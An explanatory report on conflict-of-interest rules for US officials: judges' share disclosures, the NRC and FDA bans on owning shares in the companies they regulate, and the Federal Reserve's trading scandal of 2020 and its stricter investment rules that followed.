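If the judges did not know about their shares, the shares cannot have swayed them, but recusal was not protecting anybody in these cases either. Recusal works only if the judge keeps track of everything her household owns, including shares her husband's broker has just bought, and recognises each company when it appears in a case, possibly under a subsidiary's name. A litigant cannot tell whether a judge who failed to recuse herself did so by mistake or deliberately. Executive officials can make the same mistake, and section 208 applies only to interests they know about.

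In *Federal Judges Make Tidy Profit Ruling in Favor of Companies They Own* (2021), Joe Patrice put more of the blame on the rules. He complained that the judges' code of conduct lets them own shares but not hand control to a *blind trust*, in which a manager invests the money without telling the owner what he buys. A bill that Senator Schiff's office (2026) summarised in July would make blind trusts compulsory for all federal judges, their spouses and their dependent children. This would reverse the logic of section 455, under which a judge must know what she owns in order to recuse herself, because a blind trust protects litigants only if she doesn't know. A new trust gives little protection at first, because the judge remembers what she put into it.

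### Putting the reports online

In its *FLP Congressional Testimony on Financial Disclosures* (October 2021), the Free Law Project asked Congress to ban judges from owning individual shares and to put all their disclosure reports online. Congress agreed only to the second request. Judges already filed annual reports, but the public could not read them online. The *Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act* (2022) required the courts' administrative office to publish the reports in an online database. It also required judges to report individual trades.

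A judge must now report any trade above $1,000 by herself, her spouse or a dependent child. The report is due 30 days after she learns of the trade or 45 days after the trade, whichever comes first, and she may have to pay $200 if she is late, according to the journal Judicature's *The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act*. The administrative office then has 90 days to post the report. If both take the full time allowed, a litigant may wait 135 days to learn that the judge has bought shares in the opposing party.

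In practice he may wait longer. Bloomberg Law's *New Disclosure Site Slow to Post Judicial Stock Trading Reports* found that in October 2023 the newest trade report online was one a judge had submitted in April. Annual reports have been late too. Fix the Court, a group that lobbied for the Act, counts how many are online at each August deadline. *It's Disclosure Deadline Day* (2025) found 616 of 2,369 judges' reports for 2024, or 26 per cent. *Judiciary Posts Only About Half of Required Disclosures by Statutory Deadline* (2026) found 1,184 of 2,388 judges' reports for 2025, or 49.6 per cent. The group would accept 90 per cent as full compliance, because between 5 and 10 per cent of judges get extensions. A year after the reports for 2024 were due, only 87.5 per cent were online.

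More than 99 per cent of judges file each year, according to the latest update of Fix the Court's *Tidbits and Factoids Everyone Should Know About Judicial Financial Disclosures* (2023), so they are not the main cause of the delay. Congress gave the administrative office no extra money for the work, and the office had not asked for more disclosure staff since the 2024 fiscal year. The office faces no penalty for missing the deadline. About a tenth of judges ask to black out details, and other judges and the US Marshals have to help check each request. The office was moving to new software, which may speed up the process.

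These figures measure how quickly the public can see the reports, not whether judges now sit on fewer cases involving companies whose shares they own. Finding that out would require another comparison of holdings with court records.

### Decisions that move every price

Even an official who knows what she owns may find recusal impractical if her conflicts come up often. Under the regulations, she is to notify her supervisor, who can give her other work. If the conflict is substantial, the agency can order her to sell the asset, and some agencies forbid owning whole classes of shares.

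A central banker who is recused from interest-rate decisions cannot be given other work instead. Because interest rates affect nearly every price, a strict recusal rule would exclude everyone with savings or a mortgage from setting them. Section 208 avoids this by not covering such decisions. Under the regulations, a matter that affects an official's holdings only through the general economy does not count as having a direct effect on them, and broad economic policy does not count as a particular matter. The regulations also expressly allow directors of the regional Federal Reserve Banks to consider monetary policy regardless of what they own.

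Under section 208, an official who owns $16,000 of shares in a company bidding for a government contract commits a crime if she helps to choose the winning bid without a waiver. If winning would raise the share price by 1 per cent, she stands to gain $160. The section does not stop an official who owns $2 million of shares in various companies from voting on interest rates, even if the decision will raise their prices by 1 per cent, a gain of $20,000 for her.

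## Share bans for nuclear and drug regulators

Section 208 covers the daily work of an engineer who reviews reactor licences, so if she owns shares in six electricity companies, her supervisor may run out of work she is allowed to do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, and the FDA avoid this problem by forbidding staff to own shares in the companies they regulate.

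### The agencies' reasons

Federal employees may not own anything their agency bans by regulation, according to *Prohibited financial interests* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. An agency may impose a ban if it finds that the holdings would make reasonable people doubt the agency's impartiality.

The NRC explained its share ban in *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994). It wanted the public to trust that its decisions are impartial and that its staff do not profit from sensitive information. It also expected the ban to help it do its job "by avoiding widespread disqualification of employees from the performance of their official duties."

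That last reason is the most persuasive, because it holds even if no engineer has ever favoured a company whose shares she owned. But the commission gave no figures on how often shares had biased its staff or kept them from their work. It had banned such holdings for years, and it skipped public comment on the new version of the ban because it affected only employees and their families.

The FDA relies more on its own power to justify its ban. The agency tells recruits in its *Prohibited Financial Interests Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees* (2023) that it needs a broad ban because it is a "unique consumer protection agency" whose decisions affect large parts of the economy. Its 1970s rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (1978), already required employees' actions to be "free from suspicion of partiality".

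### The NRC's list

The NRC's ban is in section 5801.102 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Covered employees may not own securities issued by any organisation on a list that the commission publishes at least once a year. The list must include companies that hold or have applied for reactor licences, reactor manufacturers, engineering firms that serve nuclear plants, businesses that process nuclear fuel or dispose of nuclear waste, and the parent companies of all these.

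The NRC (2025) list issued in January 2025 includes large utilities such as Duke Energy, as well as Abilene Christian University, which appears among the reactor licensees and applicants. New entries included TerraPower, a reactor developer, and two funds that specialise in nuclear energy. A company can be listed even if the nuclear industry provides only a small part of its sales, as with Honeywell. The ban applies to holdings "in any amount", including a single share.

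The word "securities" covers bonds and options as well as shares. Unlike Judge Barbier, an NRC employee would have to sell a listed company's debentures. This seems the better rule for a regulator, since a utility that loses its licence may struggle to repay its debts. Employees may own city or state bonds, however, unless the bond's main purpose is to pay for a reactor or a facility for low-level nuclear waste.

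A fund that specialises in energy or utilities is banned if more than 25 per cent of its assets are in organisations on the agency's list. If an inspector puts $10,000 into a utilities fund with 30 per cent of its assets in those organisations, she has an indirect stake of $3,000 and must sell the fund. If she puts $100,000 into a general fund with 3 per cent of its assets in them, she has the same stake but can keep the fund. The difference is hard to justify by the size of her stake, but the rule is easy to follow because the agency's lawyers check the specialist funds and list the banned ones.

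The ban covers the commissioners, the inspector general, senior executives and anyone else whose duties make a ban necessary for public confidence. The NRC (2026) updated its list of these positions in August. The list includes everyone in the main reactor offices in grades GG-14 and GG-15, the top two ordinary pay grades. It also includes investigators, budget analysts who work on licence fees and the resident inspectors who work at the plants. Below senior level, the ban does not apply to staff in computing, personnel, public affairs or technical training. A junior engineer in a reactor office may own nuclear shares if her position is not on the list, though section 208 still limits what she can work on.

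An employee's spouse and minor children may not own listed securities either. Before 1994 the ban covered everyone in the household, but the commission narrowed it to match the government-wide rules. An inspector's adult son who lives with her can now own shares in the plant she inspects.

### Selling up

A newly covered employee must certify whether she, her spouse or her minor children own any listed securities, and the family has 90 days from her appointment to sell them. They also have 90 days if the commission adds a company to the list, or if they acquire its shares through a gift, marriage or inheritance. In those cases the employee must report the holding within 30 days. Until the family sells the securities, she recuses herself from any matter that would affect their value.

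The chairman can extend the deadline for undue hardship, or waive the ban on narrow grounds. He may grant a waiver if he decides that public confidence does not require a sale in the particular case, or if the law prevents a sale, for example because the shares belong to a family trust and the trustee refuses to sell. Even with a waiver, the employee may not work on matters that affect the shares unless she gets a separate waiver under section 208.

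Selling can also bring a tax bill. Suppose a new inspector paid $20,000 for shares that are now worth $100,000. She has to pay capital gains tax on her $80,000 profit, which at a rate of 15 per cent comes to $12,000. A *certificate of divestiture* from the Office of Government Ethics lets her defer it. The NRC's *Overview of the Prohibited Securities Rule and Certificates of Divestiture* (2021) describes the procedure:

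1. She writes to the agency's lawyers, telling them exactly how many shares she has, how she got them and why she must sell.
2. If she seems eligible, the lawyers forward her request to the Office of Government Ethics with her latest financial disclosure report.
3. She waits for a decision before selling, because the office cannot issue a certificate for shares that she has already sold.
4. After the sale she has 60 days to put the money into US government bonds or diversified funds.
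5. She reports the exchange on her tax return for that year.

If she puts the full $100,000 into a diversified fund, she pays no tax for now. If she later sells the fund for $130,000, her taxable gain is $110,000, which is the original $80,000 plus the fund's $30,000. Until then, she can keep the $12,000 invested.

The certificate doesn't help someone who sells at a loss. It is usually unnecessary for shares in a retirement account, because the owner can normally swap investments there without paying tax. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet*, employees cannot get one for shares they bought while the ban applied to them.

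### The FDA's 10 per cent test

*Prohibited financial interests applicable to employees of the Food and Drug Administration*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars FDA employees, their spouses and minor children from having a financial interest in a *significantly regulated organization*. This is one that made at least 10 per cent of its sales in its last financial year from FDA-regulated products, such as drugs, medical devices, food, cosmetics and tobacco. The agency publishes lists of companies and funds to help employees check their holdings.

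An FDA employee can own shares in a conglomerate with sales of $100 billion, including $8 billion (8 per cent) from medical devices, but not in a company with sales of $50 million, including $6 million (12 per cent) from cosmetics. The test ignores the absolute size of the regulated business. This makes some sense, because a shareholder's gain depends on how much a decision matters to the whole company. If the employee reviews devices, section 208 still applies to her shares in the conglomerate.

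A start-up may have no sales while it waits for approval of its first drug, which is when the FDA's decision matters most to its shareholders. The ban therefore covers a company without sales if it works mainly in fields that the FDA regulates, or if its research is likely to lead to a regulated product. It also covers private companies. It does not cover technology companies that provide digital health tools, but the FDA checks whether an employee's shares in them conflict with the employee's job.

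Unlike the NRC's ban, the FDA's ban applies to every regular employee. A food inspector has to sell her drug shares even if she never handles a decision about drugs. Such an inspector would have no drug decisions to recuse herself from, so the case for covering her has to rest on public confidence or on the chance that a colleague will tell her something useful for trading.

The FDA makes an exception for employees who do not have to file a financial disclosure report. They, their spouses and their minor children may together own up to $15,000 of shares in any one regulated company, or more if the general exemption under section 208 is higher. They must own less than 1 per cent of the company, and all such holdings must make up less than half of the family's investments. For a laboratory assistant's family with $60,000 invested, the total must stay below $30,000, so they could hold $14,000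 in each of two drug companies but not in a third.

The $15,000 limit applies to the value of the shares when the family acquired them, or when the employee joined the FDA if that was later. A $14,000 holding could therefore grow to $40,000 without violating the ban. But the exemption under section 208 depends on the shares' current value, so the employee would have to step aside from an application by that company.

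The main text of the regulation lets any FDA employee keep a pension or other benefit from a former job with a drug company. The FDA allows this only if the benefit does not force her to step aside from duties that are "critical or central" to her position. A note to the regulation supports this condition, because it lets the agency prohibit any individual holding that seriously conflicts with an employee's duties. A recruit who reads only the main text could miss the condition.

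The commissioner can make other exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", and an internal review board considers the requests. The board does not consider it exceptional for an employee to have bought or inherited shares, received them as a gift or acquired them through marriage.

### Outside advisers

The FDA's ban does not apply to *special government employees*, whom the government appoints to work no more than 130 days in a year. They include the outside experts on the FDA's advisory committees, which number more than 30, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The FDA checks the investments that these experts disclose and relies on recusal and on waivers, which are easier for advisers to get. FDA staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before a panel on peptides in July 2026, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for specialists in drug and device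 regulation.

The NRC exempts most special government employees too, but not the members of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards or the judges on its licensing boards. An outside expert on reactors may therefore have to sell the kind of shares that an outside expert on drugs could keep. She also has to pay any capital gains tax immediately, because special government employees are not eligible for a certificate of divestiture. However, the NRC chairman can grant them a waiver if selling would cause substantial financial hardship.

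| | NRC | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff under the ban | Senior staff and listed positions | All regular employees |
| Companies under the ban | Those on the annual list, however small their nuclear business | Those with at least 10% of sales from regulated products, and start-ups in regulated fields |
| Small holdings | Not allowed | Up to $15,000 or more per company, for staff who file no disclosure report |
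| Funds under the ban | Energy and utility funds with over 25% in listed organisations | Funds that aim to concentrate on regulated companies |
| Outside advisers | Reactor safety committee and licensing judges under the ban | Exempt |
| Time for a new employee to sell | 90 days from appointment | 90 days from the due date of her first report, usually 30 days after she starts |
| Exceptions | Chairman decides | Commissioner or a delegate decides |

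The NRC's rule is stricter about what people may own, while the FDA's covers more people. NRC employees can also check a list to know for certain whether a company's shares are banned. At the FDA, a company can cross the 10 per cent threshold after a good year for its drug business, and employees have to notice and report it themselves.

### 51 missing forms

Until 1994 the NRC made covered employees certify every year that they were obeying the ban. It dropped this requirement because the certificates had rarely revealed a violation. The lack of violations was weak evidence that the certificates were useless, since employees who knew they had to sign one had a good reason to sell banned shares first.

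The NRC Office of the Inspector General published its *Audit of the NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* on 30 September 2021. The auditors had asked the general counsel's office for all the certificates that employees sign when they start a covered job. The office estimated that it had about 400 and sent 40 of its own choosing. The auditors made further requests for 171 certificates and received 14, five of which employees had completed only after starting the job. They then searched the agency's ethics database for 60 people who had recently joined, left or changed jobs and who seemed to fall under the ban. Certificates were missing for 51 of them, or 85 per cent.

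The finding shows that the NRC often could not tell whether its staff were complying. It doesn't mean that 85 per cent of covered employees had broken the ban or failed to sign. The auditors chose the 60 by judgement, not at random, and the NRC had not moved its old certificates into the database when it set up the system in 2019.

Between 2019 and 2021, two covered employees asked for waivers for banned securities they had acquired in 2009. Another employee moved into a covered job in November 2019 and did not report her banned securities until April 2020. A separate investigation found that an employee had held banned securities for five years in a covered job, and had learned of the rule only after a promotion that required a financial disclosure report.

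The auditors mostly blamed poor organisation. The general counsel's office and the personnel office each thought the other should collect certificates when existing employees moved into covered jobs. The agency's written instructions asked employees to return the form only if they owned banned securities, although the form also had a statement for people who owned none. A missing form could therefore mean that an employee had nothing to declare or that she had never heard of the ban.

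Training did not help much, because many employees received it only when they joined. In reply to four requests for waivers or extensions, a former chairman wrote that the employees should have known about the ban from a yearly announcement, but the auditors pointed out that people change jobs throughout the year.

The inspector general made six recommendations to the NRC. The agency should settle which office handles the forms, check that employees submit them on time, and keep records that outsiders can audit. It should also correct its instructions, finish a written guide for the two offices, and train all its staff every year. The training recommendation included having covered employees sign a certificate annually, as they had before 1994. The NRC offered no formal comments.

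At the time of the audit, some covered employees did not have to file financial disclosure reports, so the certificate was the main check on them. By August 2026, every position on the NRC's list of covered jobs also required a disclosure report. This should help the agency find banned shares even if a certificate goes missing, provided that someone compares the reports with the list of banned shares.

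### What a share ban leaves out

Several recent disputes at the FDA have involved family ties or motives that a share ban does not cover. In February 2026 the health department's inspector general was investigating whether the FDA's deputy chief of staff had used a sham divorce to get round conflict-of-interest rules, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Senior FDA Official Under OIG Investigation Over Divorce, Assets* (2026). His former wife is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in some health start-ups. The allegation is unproven, but under any ban that extends to spouses, a couple who divorce can keep assets they would otherwise have had to sell.

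The ban also covers shares owned by a spouse, but not the spouse's job. Shuren, the former head of the FDA's medical device centre, was married to a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, so the agency had to rely on recusal to keep his work separate from hers. In 2024 MedTech Dive reported that he had been advised to be more careful about his recusal obligations. The law firm said it was confident his wife had complied with all the rules.

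An official can also have a personal motive unrelated to shares. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, head of the FDA's drug centre, wrote on LinkedIn that a kidney drug made by Aurinia Pharmaceuticals had not been shown to benefit patients directly. Aurinia's shares fell by 20 per cent, wiping out more than $350 million, according to a lawsuit the company filed in November. Aurinia alleged that Tidmarsh was pursuing a vendetta against its board chair, who had earlier helped to force him out of executive jobs at other companies. Tidmarsh had deleted the post and said he wrote it in a personal capacity. He resigned on the day Aurinia sued, after officials began reviewing concerns about his personal conduct (AP, *FDA's top drug regulator resigns after federal officials probe 'serious concerns'*, 2025).

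If the allegation is true, a share ban could not have removed his motive. But the fall in Aurinia's share price still supports a ban, because anyone who knew about the post in advance could have made money by betting against the company, and the FDA's ban forbids its employees to hold such a bet.

The FDA's ban does not cover officials at other agencies, who can affect the same companies. Alicia Jackson founded Evernow, an online platform for menopause treatment, and later became head of ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research. At a press conference in November 2025, she supported removing the strongest safety warnings from hormone therapies. She still owned at least $115,000 of Evernow shares, according to ProPublica's *Top U.S. Health Official Backed a Medication Policy Shift*.

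It is unclear whether Jackson had any part in the decision to remove the warnings. An FDA expert panel had recommended removing them before she joined the government. The health department later placed her on leave while it considered the facts. Even at the FDA, the automatic ban might not have covered her shares if the agency had classed Evernow as a digital health company. Ethics officials would then have had to decide whether the shares conflicted with her particular job.

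## The Federal Reserve's trading scandal and its stricter rules

Section 208 lets central bankers vote on interest rates regardless of what they own, so the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, needs its own rules. Until 2022, these did little more than bar officials from owning bank shares and from trading in the days around a rate decision. Three senior officials traded within those limits during the market panic of 2020. By mid-January 2022, all three had left and the Fed had announced some of the strictest trading rules in the US government.

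### What the three officials traded

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, meets eight times a year and has twelve voting members. Seven are the governors, who form the Fed's Board in Washington. The other five are the president of the New York Fed and four of the eleven other regional Reserve Bank presidents, who take turns voting. Presidents without a vote still attend the meetings and read the same confidential papers.

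In 2020 Reserve Bank presidents could not own shares or bonds issued by a bank, or by a *primary dealer*, a firm that trades government debt directly with the Fed. Each could own no more than $50,000 of Treasury bonds and notes, the federal government's longer-term debt, and had to keep any investment for at least 30 days. They could not trade during a blackout period that ran from the second Saturday before an FOMC meeting to midnight on its last day, unless they had given the order beforehand. Officials were also supposed to avoid trades whose timing might look like the use of inside information, but they judged this for themselves.

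Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had a vote on interest rates in 2020 and that year made trades worth at least $1 million in 22 shares and funds, including Amazon, Chevron and Johnson & Johnson (Fortune, 2021). The Fed's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, later examined his brokerage records. Carroll (2024) explains in *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 22-0030-I Reserve Bank Trading Activity* that Kaplan mostly held large amounts of shares in single companies and sold options on them. Suppose he owned shares priced at $7 and sold someone the right to buy them at $8. He would keep the fee, and if the price rose above $8, the buyer could buy the shares at $8 on any day before the option expired.

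Option holders bought General Electric shares from Kaplan three times during blackout periods, twice on 9 June and once on 9 December 2020. The sales were within the rules because he had agreed to the options before the blackouts began.

Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had no vote on the FOMC in 2020 but took part in its meetings. He invested in four mortgage real estate investment trusts, companies that hold home loans or securities made from them. The trusts invested heavily in *agency mortgage-backed securities*, which are bundles of home loans guaranteed by a body such as Fannie Mae. On 15 March 2020 the FOMC announced that it would buy at least $200 billion of these securities, and purchases that large can be expected to support their price. Rosengren made 42 reportable trades in the four trusts that year, up from three in a single trust in 2019.

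He does not appear to have planned these trades to profit from the announcement. His four largest purchases, each between $50,001 and $250,000, came on 5 and 20 February, and every purchase after the announcement was for $50,000 or less. But he was helping to decide whether the Fed should buy the assets that his trusts held. He also gave speeches in 2020 warning about trouble in commercial property. When Board officials asked him about the trusts in September 2021, he called them a "blind spot".

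On 24 February 2020, Board vice chair Richard Clarida and his wife sold shares in three stock-market funds. Three days later they sold a bond fund, put the money into another stock-market fund and bought back into one of the original three. Axios' *Fed watchdog* (2022) recounts that this second set of trades came the day before an announcement that the Fed stood ready to support the economy.

In Carroll's *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 22-0028-I Board Trading Activity* (2024), Clarida explains that he first wanted cash because nobody knew how serious the pandemic would be. By 27 February he understood that share prices had fallen about 15 per cent in two weeks, and he was optimistic about the economy. He said the couple moved money between shares, bonds and cash about twice a year. The investigators found that his account was consistent with the brokerage records and market conditions,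 though such records cannot show how much he was thinking about a coming announcement when he traded.

On 23 March 2020, after some Reserve Bank presidents had raised the issue, the Board's ethics staff asked senior officials to consider avoiding unnecessary trades. Kaplan, Rosengren and Clarida made no such trades until the request lapsed on 30 April. Rosengren bought more shares in one of his trusts on 4 May, while the Fed's emergency programmes were still running.

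### How the trades came out

Reserve Bank presidents listed their trades once a year on a form that the public could see only on request. Kaplan's form for 2020 gave the date of his trades as "multiple", as his earlier ones had. In 2021 the Board's ethics staff recommended listing the actual dates, partly because the Fed had played a large role in the markets that year. Kaplan replied through the Dallas Fed's general counsel that he had no time to change the form before it was due. He had given her a separate list of dates, which she checked against the blackout periods. She told investigators that she did not send the list to the Board because the public might then have been able to obtain it.

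The checks on Rosengren's form were no better. The Boston Fed's lawyers checked it for banned assets and trades in blackout periods. The Board's ethics official acknowledged receiving the form in July 2021 and raised no concern about the mortgage trusts. Nobody compared it with his brokerage statements, which showed 15 trades in the trusts that he had left off the form.

*Dallas Fed's Robert Kaplan was an active buyer and seller of stocks* (Fox Business, 2021) reports that eleven of the twelve Reserve Banks gave reporters their presidents' forms in early September, and that Kaplan's million-dollar trades stood out from the modest ones of most other presidents. *Trading tantrum?* (Marte, Schneider and Saphir, Reuters, 2021) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg broke the story. On 9 September, both presidents said they would sell their shares, in statements that The Bond Buyer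 called near-identical.

The controversy continued after the sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, to ban officials from owning shares. Rosengren left on 30 September and Kaplan on 8 October. Kaplan said the attention to his finances "risks becoming a distraction".

The Board asked the inspector general on 4 October to investigate both men and Clarida. While answering the investigators' questions, Clarida found that he had failed to disclose his sales of 24 February, and he told the ethics staff on 22 October. The Fed had described the purchases of 27 February as routine rebalancing, but they look less routine because he had sold out of one of the same funds three days earlier. *The New York Times* reported his corrected form in January 2022. He resigned on 14 January, about two weeks before his term as a governor was due to end.

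### What the inspector general concluded

The inspector general's office cleared Clarida in July 2022 and closed the cases of Kaplan and Rosengren in January 2024, more than two years after they left. It found that none of the three broke the trading laws or policies it reviewed. After consulting government experts on insider trading, it decided it did not have enough evidence to refer anyone to law enforcement.

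The conflict-of-interest law did not apply either. The Office of Government Ethics advised that the Fed's purchases of mortgage securities were not a "particular matter" under section 208, because they served a large and diverse group of people. Rosengren could therefore legally take part in deciding to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of the securities his trusts held.

Carroll did find that both presidents had created an appearance of a conflict of interest that could make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. Kaplan had done so by disclosing neither his trading dates nor his options, and Rosengren by leaving trades unreported and dealing more heavily in the trusts while the Fed was supporting the mortgage market. The office also blamed the rules, saying they had not done enough to support public confidence.

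The office also looked into Powell. In December 2019 the financial advisers to a charitable trust he had set up sold five funds during a blackout period. His wife, as trustee, had asked for cash to pay charities, and one adviser later admitted that his team had overlooked the dates. The investigators found no evidence that Powell or his wife knew about the trades at the time.

### What officials may hold and what they may buy

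The Federal Reserve (2021) announced new rules on 21 October, before any of the investigations had finished. The FOMC adopted them in February 2022. Most took effect on 1 May, and the requirements for advance notice and approval of trades followed on 1 July, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC formally adopts comprehensive new rules for investment and trading activity* (2022). The rules apply to the governors, the Reserve Bank presidents, certain senior staff, and the spouses and minor children of all these officials.

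The Federal Reserve's current policy, the *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading for Committee Participants* (2022), bans officials from holding some assets and from buying others. The committee last reaffirmed it in January 2026.

| Asset | May an official keep it? | May she buy more? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad funds | Yes | Yes, with notice and approval |
| Shares in one company, or a fund for one industry | Yes | No |
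| Treasury bills (government debt of a year or less) | Yes, until they mature | Yes, with notice and approval |
| Treasury bonds and notes, agency securities | No | No |
| Bonds of a single company, city or state | No | No |
| Cryptocurrency, commodities or foreign currency as investments | No | No |
| Options and other derivatives | No | No |
| Bank shares, under older rules | No | No |

The policy's only stated aim is the general one of preserving public confidence, but the trades of 2020 suggest reasons for many of its rules. The Fed buys Treasury bonds and agency securities to influence interest rates, so an official who owns them has a stake in how much it buys. The ban also covers funds and trusts that concentrate on these assets, such as Rosengren's. Treasury bills are less of a problem because they are short-term, and an official who must hold them until they mature cannot profit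 by selling when their price rises.

Powell's investments in 2020 show why the policy also bans individual bonds. He owned 26 bonds issued by states, cities and other public bodies, worth at least $1.45 million. That April the Fed announced that it would buy up to $500 billion of short-term debt from states and large cities and counties. The investigators found no violation, since the programme was not a particular matter and Powell had not traded the bonds that year. A rule that restricted only trading would not have affected these holdings, but the new ban would have required him to sell them.

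Derivatives can turn a small change in interest rates into a large profit. They can also let an outsider choose the date of an official's trade, as happened with Kaplan's options. The policy also forbids *short selling*, which is a bet that a price will fall, and buying investments with borrowed money.

The rule on company shares is more lenient. The Federal Reserve's *FAQs* explain that an official may keep shares she owned when the policy first applied to her, or that she later inherits, unless another ethics rule forbids them. She may not use the dividends to buy more. The rule prevents her from buying shares on good news without forcing her to sell those she already has. However, she still gains whenever a decision raises the price of the shares she kept.

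The bans have exceptions. Officials may own rental property, although interest rates affect house prices. The ban on gold applies to bars but not to wedding rings. Officials may also buy shares in a small family business, and their spouses may receive shares from an employer, but selling either still requires notice and approval.

Newly covered officials have six months to sell banned assets. Governors can apply for a certificate of divestiture to defer the tax on their gains. Federal law does not let Reserve Bank employees, including the banks' presidents, receive one, so they have to pay the tax immediately.

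### Forty-five days' notice

An official who wants to buy or sell a permitted investment must notify the ethics staff at least 45 days ahead, stating the investment, the amount and a period of no more than seven days in which she will trade. She may not withdraw the notice, and if the staff approve the trade, she must make it within that period.

To see how today's rule would work, suppose that on Friday 5 March 2021 an official learned that the FOMC was likely to surprise investors by raising interest rates at its meeting ending on 17 March. She expected share prices to fall and wanted to sell a stock-market fund first.

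- On 5 March she could still submit a notice, but the blackout period starting the next day would stop her from submitting one until 19 March.
- Forty-five days after 5 March is 19 April, which fell in the next blackout period, from 17 to 29 April.
- The first day on which she could sell was therefore 30 April.

By then investors would have known about the March decision for 44 days, and about the April decision too, so her inside knowledge would have been worthless. The notice period suits the FOMC's timetable, since its eight meetings a year are about 46 days apart on average.

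The ban on withdrawing a notice makes the notice requirement far more effective. Without the ban, an official could give notice of a sale every month, wait to see what she learned, and cancel each sale that no longer looked profitable. For the same reason, the FAQs prohibit limit orders, which are instructions to a broker to trade only if the price reaches a certain level.

The rule would also have stopped Clarida. To buy funds on 27 February 2020, he would have had to give notice by 13 January, before he could have known that share prices would plunge. If he had given notice on 27 February, he could not have bought anything until 12 April.

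Clarida did not consult the ethics staff before those trades because the staff had already approved the funds as suitable investments. Officials now need approval for each trade, so someone can check whether the asset is banned and whether trading is allowed on that date. Reserve Bank officials need approval from both their own bank and the Board.

The policy's one-year holding period prevents quick profits. On 31 December 2019 Clarida bought shares in one of the funds that he sold 55 days later, on 24 February. This met the old 30-day minimum, but under the new rule he would have had to keep the December shares until the end of 2020.

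Some inside knowledge stays valuable for longer than 45 days. If an official knows that she and most of her colleagues intend to raise rates repeatedly over the next year, and investors do not expect it, a sale two months later can still save her money. The notice rule also gives her a new reason to care about share prices at a particular time. If she has promised to sell $500,000 of a fund between 30 April and 6 May, a decision on 28 April that lifts the market by 1 per cent earns her $5,000. She would have had a similar paper gain without the notice, but with it she knows she must sell that week.

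Automatic investments are another small gap in the rules. An official with approval to put $1,000 a month into a fund may raise this to $2,000, or stop, without giving notice again. She could do so because of something she learned at work, though the sums would usually be small.

### Blackouts, market stress and disclosure

The notice rule applies alongside the older blackout period, during which covered officials may neither trade nor submit notices. If they could submit notices, an official could read the confidential options for the next meeting and immediately give notice of a trade. The Fed has extended the blackout by a day, to the end of the day after each meeting, so that it matches the period when officials may not speak publicly about monetary policy.

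Blackouts around scheduled meetings were inadequate in early 2020 because the Fed was making major decisions between meetings. Clarida traded about a week before the March blackout began. The policy therefore also bars officials from trading during a *financial market stress period*. The Board's general counsel decides, in consultation with the chair, when such a period begins and ends. Trades that the ethics staff had already approved must still go ahead, so that officials cannot use a crisis to escape trades they regret.

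This protection depends on someone declaring the period early enough. In 2020 the ethics staff did not ask officials to stop trading until 23 March, almost four weeks after Clarida's purchases. A similar delay today would matter less, because the notice rule would already prevent a sudden trade like his.

Reserve Bank presidents must now report a trade within 30 days of learning of it, and no more than 45 days after it was made. Their banks should post the report online within another 30 days. The public should see any trade within 75 days, whereas it took about 20 months to learn of those Rosengren made in January 2020. Prompt reports let outsiders compare a trade with the Fed's decisions while those decisions are still recent, although they cannot stop a bad trade.

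### The staff outside the policy

The inspector general's office reviewed the new rules and found that they applied to very few of the people with inside knowledge. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Further Enhance the Design and Effectiveness* (2023) counted 61 covered officials in September 2022. Only 44 of the 89 people who attended that month's FOMC meeting were covered. Tealbook B, a confidential document that gives the committee three policy options five days before it meets, was accessible to 291 people.

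Staff not covered by the stricter rules still had to observe blackout periods and avoid shares in banks and primary dealers, but they did not need approval for their trades or have to keep investments for a year. One Board official said the Fed was most concerned about the people who control monetary policy. Another said that stricter rules might discourage people from working on monetary policy, and that checking more trades would need more staff. These are sensible reasons for treating a governor differently from an economist, but an economist who has read Tealbook B can make the same profitable trade, even though only the governor can change the decision.

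The Board and most Reserve Banks also accepted officials' forms without checking them, so they could not tell if someone had left out a trade or failed to get approval. Some Board officials thought that collecting brokerage statements would be excessive or not worth the cost, but the inspector general's office pointed out that the New York Fed already did it. About 2,400 of the New York Fed's employees, or 82 per cent, needed approval for trades, and its computer system checked their statements for violations.

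In January 2024 the FOMC amended the policy in response. It extended the policy to staff who "regularly and materially" advise the committee's participants, and told the ethics staff to collect brokerage statements from all covered officials and from a random sample of other people with the most sensitive information. The collection requirement applied only to statements from after 31 December 2024, to allow time to explore collecting them electronically.

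These changes strengthen checking more than they widen coverage. According to the FAQs, the new category includes many but not all special advisers, and "a very small number" of other senior staff. Other employees with access to the committee's confidential information must now hold an investment for 45 days instead of 30. They also may not bet on the committee's decisions, through prediction markets or otherwise. They still do not have to give 45 days' notice or hold an investment for a year.

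The policy's list of covered officials also omits the Reserve Banks' directors, although the chair can add anyone to it. Section 208 does not fill this gap, because it lets directors consider monetary policy.

### 154 trades in blackout periods

Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed, broke the trading rules far more often than anyone in the 2021 scandal, though he apparently chose none of the trades himself. In October 2022 he corrected five years of disclosures. The inspector general's office counted 154 forbidden trades made on his behalf between March 2018 and March 2023 (Carroll, 2024, *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 23-0020-I*). Sixty were made in the spring of 2020, when the ethics staff had asked officials not to trade.

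Bostic had put his savings into managed accounts, in which outside firms chose the investments. He told investigators that he did this so that he could not use inside information. To avoid knowing about the trades, he shredded his monthly paper statements and looked at the online ones only for his year-end reporting. He thought that neither the blackout rule nor the disclosure rule applied to trades he had not directed.

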